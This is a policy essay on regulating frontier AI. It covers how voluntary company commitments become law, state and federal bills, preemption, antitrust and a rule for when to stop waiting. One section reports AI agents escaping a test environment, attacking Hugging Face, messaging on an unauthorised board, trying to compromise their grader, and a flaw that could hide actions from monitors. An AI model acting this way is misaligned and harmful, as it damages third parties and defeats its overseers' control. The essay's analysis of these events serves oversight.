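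| Duty | Earlier company promise | Vetoed SB 1047 | State laws that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company policies from 2023; Seoul commitments | Required | California and New York require developers to publish and follow one |
| Incident reports | 2023 promise to share information about risks | Within 72 hours | 72 hours in New York; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
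| Outside checks | 2023 promise of outside testing | Annual audit | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Limits on release | Some policies promised to pause or hold back dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut down | None in California or New York |

Legislators kept the duties that most large developers were already carrying out, at least in part. Companies could accept those duties easily, and officials could point to working examples. Neither state kept the limits on release, although some companies had promised such limits themselves. A promise to pause helps a company's reputation more when the company itself judges whether a pause is due, so it has good reason to resist the same rule in a statute.

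For audits, state law came before the national promise. After Wiener removed audits from SB 53, Illinois required them in its own frontier safety law, SB 315, and California returned to the subject in 2026 with laws on AI auditors. Six companies promised outside audits in the Accord that September, after Illinois had adopted its requirement, so the Accord's third layer is weak evidence that voluntary commitments lead to statutes.

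### Federal pressure on the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop state laws without waiting for Congress. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it.

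Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act under legal pressure from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, which both sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state made the change in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and that the new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. By contrast, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same month, although the tech industry had asked him to veto it.

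Federal attempts to block state AI laws have had mixed results because an executive order cannot override a state law. Congress can, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the opposition arose because the ban offered nothing in exchange. Later proposals have therefore combined preemption with federal duties.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in December 2026

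In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and be audited by licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The block on state laws and the developers' main duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

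Safety groups criticized the exchange. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

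The authors then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies grow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- All frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
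- Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, also hire a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. This would give the department a clear legal basis for the kind of intervention it improvised against Anthropic in June, and would require a written explanation and a hearing. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only under this section.

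Several of these duties began as company promises, but the verifier's standard did not. The verifier must judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A company can comply with the California and New York laws by following its own framework, even a weak one, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have an outsider assess whether the framework is good enough.

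The July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it targeted SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a new summary with floor preemption, which would preserve state laws more protective than the Act. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not endorsed the change.

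A competing bill, the American AI Security Act, would make the June order's voluntary reviews a legal requirement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

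If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from an agency that never answers. But an understaffed NSA would let models through untested, possibly several at once if developers timed their releases together. Congress would need to pay for enough testers, or the mandatory review could end up weaker than the voluntary one.

Mandatory incident reporting has the best prospects. The FRONTIER Act includes it, Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed it, and within the administration, Jay Clayton's task force has considered it. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

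The rest of the agenda will be harder to pass. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its March framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026), while the FRONTIER Act would give that power to a new official in the Commerce Department.

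Democrats do have voter support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat. But Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that when a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate discussed AI regulation on 1 December, none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

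### How preemption works as a bargaining chip

Companies want federal preemption of state AI laws, which only Congress can grant, but its value to them depends on its form. Suppose state AI laws cost a developer $90 million a year, and the duties in a federal bill would cost it $60 million.

| Form of preemption | Federal duties | Remaining state duties | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | None | $90 million | $90 million |
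| Federal law with a ceiling | $60 million | None | $60 million |
| Federal law with a floor | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million |

With a ceiling, the developer saves $30 million and has reason to support the bill. It would accept federal duties costing up to $90 million. With a floor, it pays $10 million more than it does now and will probably lobby against the bill. By moving to floor preemption, Trahan protected the states but gave up most of what she could offer the industry in exchange for audits.

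She may have decided she can now offer less. State laws are likely to become more expensive for developers, since Democrats won six more governorships and took full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If a developer expects its state costs to rise from $90 million to $150 million, a ceiling becomes worth another $60 million a year to it. Strict state laws therefore strengthen federal negotiators, even if Congress later overrides them.

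Companies describe the trade as a matter of consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, told the December panel that the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach, and that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that comes from its own assumptions about faster AI adoption. The bill count is better evidence of the problem, although few of them concern frontier safety.

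A floor is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires reports of all serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state requires reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died. The state's deadline is stricter, but its coverage is narrower. Unless Congress names an official to compare laws one provision at a time, companies and states will probably end up in court.

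A ceiling risks taking away the states' powers before the federal rules work. The FRONTIER Act gives a new office 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could avoid the gap by preempting state law on each subject only when the federal standards for that subject take effect. An expiry date like the one in the June draft would also preserve some leverage, although Fiefia, who calls three years "a lifetime in AI", thinks even that is too long.

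### Britain's promised law

Britain has the strongest government testing body of its kind but no frontier AI law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the lack of a law to a long-standing preference for regulating how people use AI, through existing regulators, instead of regulating the technology itself. ChatGPT weakened confidence in that approach, and the Conservative government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 but still did not regulate the development of frontier models.

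Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. By late 2026 the government had not introduced one, and the institute continued to test models with developers' permission.

Ministers have given several reasons. They wanted to refine their proposals and consult the public so that the law would not quickly go out of date, and they wanted it to encourage investment. They have also argued that existing regulators are best placed to handle most uses of AI. Growth became the government's main theme, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in 2025 that AI was "the greatest force for change in the world right now" and that he was "determined to harness it". According to press reports that year, ministers also wanted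 to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

Some of this is reasonable for a country in Britain's position. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A developer that disliked a British law could delay its products there and lose little by it. But the argument that a law would soon be out of date could delay legislation indefinitely, because AI will still be changing in two years' time. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator that applies broad principles to the most advanced developers, which would let officials change the details without a new Act.

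It is hard to say whether voluntary testing replaced the law. Worries about growth and relations with Washington could have stopped the bill on their own. But the institute lets ministers say Britain is dealing with the danger, and a bill that annoyed developers could reduce the institute's access to their models. The drawback of this arrangement became clear when Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. The testers had no legal right to see it earlier.

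### What separates conversion from replacement

The car makers' promise eventually became law, but Britain's voluntary AI tests have not. One difference is that the car agreement had a numerical target, a deadline and public data, so by 2007 it was clear that the agreement wasn't working. British ministers haven't said what result would show that voluntary testing is inadequate. Without such a standard, a successful test can be used to argue that a law is unnecessary, and a failed one to argue for better cooperation instead.

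Public failure also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. If the Commission had set the 2003 milestone on a straight line to the final target, at about 158 grams, ACEA would have missed it by nearly 5 grams, and officials could have started drafting a law three or four years sooner. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a milestone due within months that companies cannot reach without changing what they do.

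Companies that already keep a promise can also help turn it into law, because a statute puts the same burden on their rivals. This probably explains why disclosure moved so easily from company policies into SB 53. The incentive is much weaker for costly restrictions that no company wants to accept first. To pass those, legislators need another source of pressure, such as an accident, an election or strict laws in several states. A longer period of voluntary cooperation is unlikely to lead to such restrictions.

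A legislature can reduce its dependence on such events by passing the law before the voluntary period begins. Congress could, for example, pass an incident reporting law now, effective January 2028, and let the Commerce Department postpone it one year at a time if independent auditors confirm that every large developer is already reporting within 72 hours. Companies would have a reason to report voluntarily, and if they did not, the law would take effect without another vote. An administration friendly to developers could still grant unjustified postponements, so the statute should require the department to publish the auditors' findings and let states sue over a false certification.

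## How the approach fails and when to give it up

Limited pressure can fail even when every company keeps its promises. The terms may favour the largest companies, leave out developers who never signed, or take effect too late to keep up with the technology. An accident can also make the schedule irrelevant. Officials can watch for early signs of each of these problems.

### Terms that protect the largest firms

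In 1913 the US government was pursuing an antitrust case against AT&T, the dominant telephone company. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, wanted one national telephone system led by his company, and AT&T had bought control of the telegraph company Western Union. AT&T settled the case with a set of promises called the Kingsbury Commitment. It agreed to sell its stake in Western Union and to connect its long-distance lines to independent telephone companies that did not compete with it.

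These were real concessions, since an independent company in a small town could now offer long-distance calls. But AT&T still owned the network that the independents depended on. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis Graham Act, which treated telephone service as a natural monopoly (a business that one company can supposedly run better than several). The Act let AT&T buy competitors if a federal regulator approved. By 1934 the regulator had approved 271 of 274 requests, according to Adam Thierer's 1994 history, *Unnatural Monopoly*. The government did not break up AT&T until 1984, after another antitrust case. Congress deserves much of the blame for the monopoly, because it removed the limits on buying rivals. But the settlement had already ended the lawsuit that might have produced a stronger remedy.

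AI companies now want relief from antitrust law as part of a safety bargain. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

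Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't need an exemption because the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI said it could start without one.

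On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to companies using "collective restraint" as a shortcut. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

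Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of an illegal agreement, but a detailed pacing agreement would be legally riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it. The lawsuit therefore gives cautious companies a reason, or an excuse, to refuse a joint commitment that officials want.

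An early sign of this failure is that the largest companies propose a term and smaller ones, which were not at the talks, oppose it. Officials can respond by treating information sharing separately from decisions about products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed similar protection for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, legislators have added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

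None of this would protect an agreement about when to release a model. If officials want all developers to wait, they should ask Congress for the power to order a delay. The companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with their rivals, and small developers could argue for different treatment before the law passed.

### Developers outside the agreement

Some signatories may leave the work of complying to others, but a developer that never signed has no obligations under the agreement. The most important non-signatories are Chinese companies, which also make many of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

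In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The best open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's account, followed by two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. Nobody can convert this gap directly into months of lag, and a model that trails on average may be much closer on a particular dangerous skill.

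The lag between American and Chinese developers limits how long a promise to withhold a model can keep its capabilities out of circulation. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into hospital networks, and a Chinese developer will release an equally capable one for anyone to download seven months later. If the American company withholds its model for three months, hospitals get three months to repair their systems before anyone can buy it, and another four before the Chinese model is released. If the company withholds it for a year, the last five months give hospitals almost no protection, and the company loses customers throughout.

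That calculation assumes the two developers work independently. But Chinese developers may learn from American models' outputs, in which case holding a model back would slow them too. Some promises are also worth having even if Chinese developers don't make them. For example, a company that keeps its own agents from escaping still prevents those accidents.

Officials should worry when a developer outside the agreement releases a model that exceeds a threshold the signatories agreed to treat as dangerous. If its weights are open, anyone can test the model on the day it appears, without the developer's permission. A slightly later warning sign is a signatory citing that model when it asks for weaker terms.

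One remedy is to use the lag to prepare. When testers find a dangerous ability in a signatory's model, the agreement could require the company to give defenders access at once and set a deadline for them to fix the most serious flaws. Governments can also regulate companies within their reach, such as cloud providers that run foreign models for local customers. This would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on private computers, so officials shouldn't count on it for the most dangerous capabilities.

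### Stages slower than the technology

The White House moved quickly at first. President Trump announced the task force that would oversee the Accord five days after companies signed it, and Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the group had adopted its charter. But the task force and the companies set no deadlines until 3 December. The first deadline, 31 December, is 93 days after the signing, and the second, 31 January 2027, is 124 days after.

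The leading model can change in much less time. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index. By 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the following day. September may have been unusually busy, but an auditor hired at the end of December will almost certainly examine different models from those that worried officials when they wrote the Accord.

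Capabilities are also growing quickly. METR measures the length of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow by about 70% in 93 days and double in 124. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure the strongest models, so these figures show the scale of the problem and are not a forecast for January.

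Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that Amodei thought AI might be able, within six to 12 months, to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The Accord's second deadline comes 141 days after his essay. If the six-month estimate is right, more than three-quarters of that time will have passed before companies have even minimum internal standards.

Tests and thresholds become outdated faster than steps such as hiring an auditor or setting up an internal team. A company can use a good auditor again for its next model, and an internal team can learn new methods. But if a threshold is based on whether a model can find a flaw in a certain program, it stops separating dangerous models from ordinary ones once every new model can find that flaw.

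An early sign of this failure is a test report on a model the company has already replaced. Newer subjects also start to take up more of the agenda. At the 3 December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

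Officials can fix part of the problem by timing checks by model development instead of the calendar. A developer might have to give testers access before every major release and whenever a model in training doubles its score on an agreed task. The testing body could update the tasks every two months without renegotiating the whole agreement. This would need more staff than the American testing centre has, and companies would want a limit on how much each update could add to their work.

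### An incident that overtakes the schedule

Washington's schedule for early access to models barely covered the source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when they escaped their test environment. Holland & Knight report that roughly 95% of them ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised and tried to compromise the system grading them. The June order gave the government access to models before release, but officials reportedly wanted ones that were almost ready to launch, and most of these agents used a model that was still in the laboratory.

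Governments reacted mainly by demanding information, as state attorneys general and the FTC did. The White House also obtained the Accord at the end of September, and California sued in November. None of these actions directly stopped a training run.

After the attack, OpenAI itself paused some work on Astra and all reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It announced a two-week pause of this kind on 18 August. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed two days after OpenAI signed the Accord and three months before the Accord required it to hire an auditor.

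OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training to an offline environment and using the company's strongest models to attack the new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine them), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and reported that the models had not found any trivial route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors.

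OpenAI's own alarm is the best explanation for its pauses. No government had ordered it to stop, the September pause followed directly from a new escape, and the work during that pause addressed that kind of failure. OpenAI also gave up valuable training time. But investigations and the threat of lawsuits had made another escape more damaging to the company, which also had a planned share sale to protect. Government pressure probably influenced OpenAI's disclosures more than its pauses. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, although it might have told many of them anyway.

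OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The first pause had not prevented the September escape, so outside confirmation would have been valuable before the second restart.

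The early signs of a large accident are smaller incidents of the same type and warnings that staff decide to ignore. OpenAI employees had noticed suspicious activity about two weeks before the July attack. A government that received reports of such cases could bring forward a later stage of the agreement before a large accident forced it to.

An agreement should also set out who approves a restart after a pause. The company could stop on its own judgment but would need an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before it resumed. If the company expected the evaluator to take months, it might avoid pausing. Officials could give the evaluator ten days to answer, then let the company resume if it published its evidence and the evaluator's objections. Officials should have a bill ready, because legislators may be willing to pass a strict measure only in the first few weeks after an accident.

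### The case for binding law now

Supporters of immediate legislation include Representative Lori Trahan and Alex Pascal of Harvard, and some developers have moved towards their position. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company supported the federal framework from Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte. He was also open to a Senate proposal by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The senators' bill would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing, according to a Reuters report cited by Asianet Newsable.

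The best argument against relying on voluntary stages is that companies can't solve a shared problem by making separate promises. A developer that slows down loses customers to one that doesn't, and if several slow down together, they risk an antitrust suit. A law could impose the same delay on all of them and would remain in force after public attention fades. OpenAI's escapes also showed that a company may discover the weaknesses in its controls only after an accident. Waiting for another voluntary stage gives companies more time to argue that their promises have made a law unnecessary.

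Congress may not be able to pass a good law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will need Republican votes in the Senate and probably the president's signature. A developer can also support the idea of regulation and then oppose the duties that would burden it most. And if legislators write a technical threshold into a statute now, they may need to pass another law within a year to correct it.

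These objections apply much less to duties that officials already understand. Congress doesn't need more experience before requiring companies to report when an agent breaks into someone else's computer. Officials who prefer staged commitments should accept a legal requirement for incident reporting, and perhaps for audits, while they learn how to write limits on training and release.

### The case for an international slowdown or halt

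In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for slower development, not a halt. He proposes starting with independent evaluators who have continuing, employee-like access to a company. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

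Others want to go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, has proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to cap the size of training runs and monitor advanced chips. After the November elections, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. A court order would bind only the American defendants, so any halt the suit achieved would not be international.

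The argument for an international agreement is strongest if AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors. Each generation could then arrive before researchers understood the last one, and a dangerous model anywhere could harm people everywhere. A voluntary American agreement can't deal with this danger, because competitors abroad would continue. An agreement between the main AI powers would also counter the developers' most effective excuse, which is that somebody less careful will win if they slow down.

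But neither Washington nor Beijing could safely rely on such an agreement without a way to detect a secret training run. Negotiators would also have to decide what evidence would let companies speed up again. Otherwise, a country might reasonably fear that a temporary slowdown would make it lose its lead permanently. All this could take years, and supporters of a halt often believe that little time is left.

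Limited pressure can produce some of what a treaty would need. Evaluators who work inside companies today could develop methods for checking compliance with a future limit, and a record of incidents could help governments agree on the danger. But if the supporters of a halt are right about the risk, governments should negotiate internationally while they are still collecting domestic commitments, because the domestic stages won't lead to a treaty unless somebody also negotiates with China.

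### The case for relying on existing law

People with very different politics think governments don't need new AI rules. Trump used part of this argument when he cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026, though he has since signed an order and the Accord. The political group Leading the Future supports candidates who favour light regulation. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, distrusts self-regulation but argues that existing law can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

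There are serious arguments for this view. Under existing law, people can already sue a company whose AI agents damage a computer network, and judges can apply old rules to harms that legislators failed to predict. New duties cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and the history of AT&T is a reason to be wary of rules that a dominant company suggests. A government that slows its own developers might also come to depend on a foreign model with fewer safeguards.

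Abiri (2025) challenges the last point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that a country can't protect itself by giving up regulation to stay ahead, because the lead won't last. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The September 2026 scores suggest a wider gap, but they use a different measure, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. His conclusion holds even with a seven-month lag, because that is still a short lead to gain in return for weaker safeguards.

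Abiri also argues that clear rules often help innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. That explanation is too simple, because both companies also benefited from subsidies and better batteries. Whether a rule helps innovation also depends on what it requires. Keeping records would probably cost a frontier developer little, but a six-month halt could cost it a great deal.

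A more basic problem with existing law is that it generally works after someone has been harmed and can prove who caused it. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years. Such lawsuits may deter another careless test, but they don't let officials see what is happening inside a laboratory now. Officials should use existing laws while also seeking access to laboratories, which those laws don't provide.

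### A rule for giving up

Officials should compare what another period of waiting is expected to win with the harm it is expected to allow. Giving up means seeking a binding rule at the price of further voluntary progress. They should keep waiting only if:

value of another period > chance of getting a binding rule × risk the rule would remove × harm of an accident

Suppose, using invented figures, that the period is six months. Officials think there is a 60% chance that companies will complete a useful audit programme worth $5 billion in avoided harm. They also expect to learn things worth another $1 billion. If demanding a law now would end the talks, waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 1, or $4 billion.

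A serious accident would cost $200 billion. The important number is how much a binding rule would reduce the chance of such an accident during those six months. The table compares a government that can impose the rule immediately with one that has only a 30% chance of getting it in time.

| Risk the rule would remove | Expected harm of waiting if the rule is certain | Expected harm of waiting at a 30% chance | Decision |
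|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | Wait in both cases |
| 2% | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | Even if certain; otherwise wait |
| 5% | $10 billion | $3 billion | Stop waiting only if certain |
| 10% | $20 billion | $6 billion | Stop waiting in both cases |

People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the risk. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That figure can't be used directly in the calculation, because it covers the whole future and includes dangers the rule might not prevent. If a tenth of the danger fell within the next six months, and the rule would remove a fifth of that portion, the figure to use would be 0.5%.

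A disaster on that scale would also cost far more than $200 billion. Even at $2 trillion, which is probably much too low, reducing the risk by 0.5 percentage points is worth $10 billion, so a government that could impose the rule immediately should do so. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would value the reduction at $100 million and continue the talks.

Pushing for legislation is easier to justify if companies would keep cooperating while Congress works on a bill, because the push would then destroy only part of the $4 billion value of their cooperation. If companies would withdraw a quarter of their cooperation, the loss is $1 billion, and a government with a 30% chance of getting the rule should start pushing once the rule would remove more than about 1.7% of risk.

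Officials also need to lower their estimate of the chance of success when a period produces nothing. Otherwise they can justify waiting forever, since the next meeting always looks promising. Suppose companies fail to complete the audit programme and officials lower their estimate of its chance of success from 60% to 30%. Another six months is then worth $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion, and a government that could impose the rule immediately should do so if that would reduce risk by at least 1.25%, instead of 2%.

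To apply the rule honestly, officials should write down their estimates before each deadline and ask someone outside the negotiations to review them afterwards. For the Accord, they should record by 31 January 2027 how many of the five promised steps they expect companies to complete, and how much they will lower their estimate of the value of waiting each time a company misses one.
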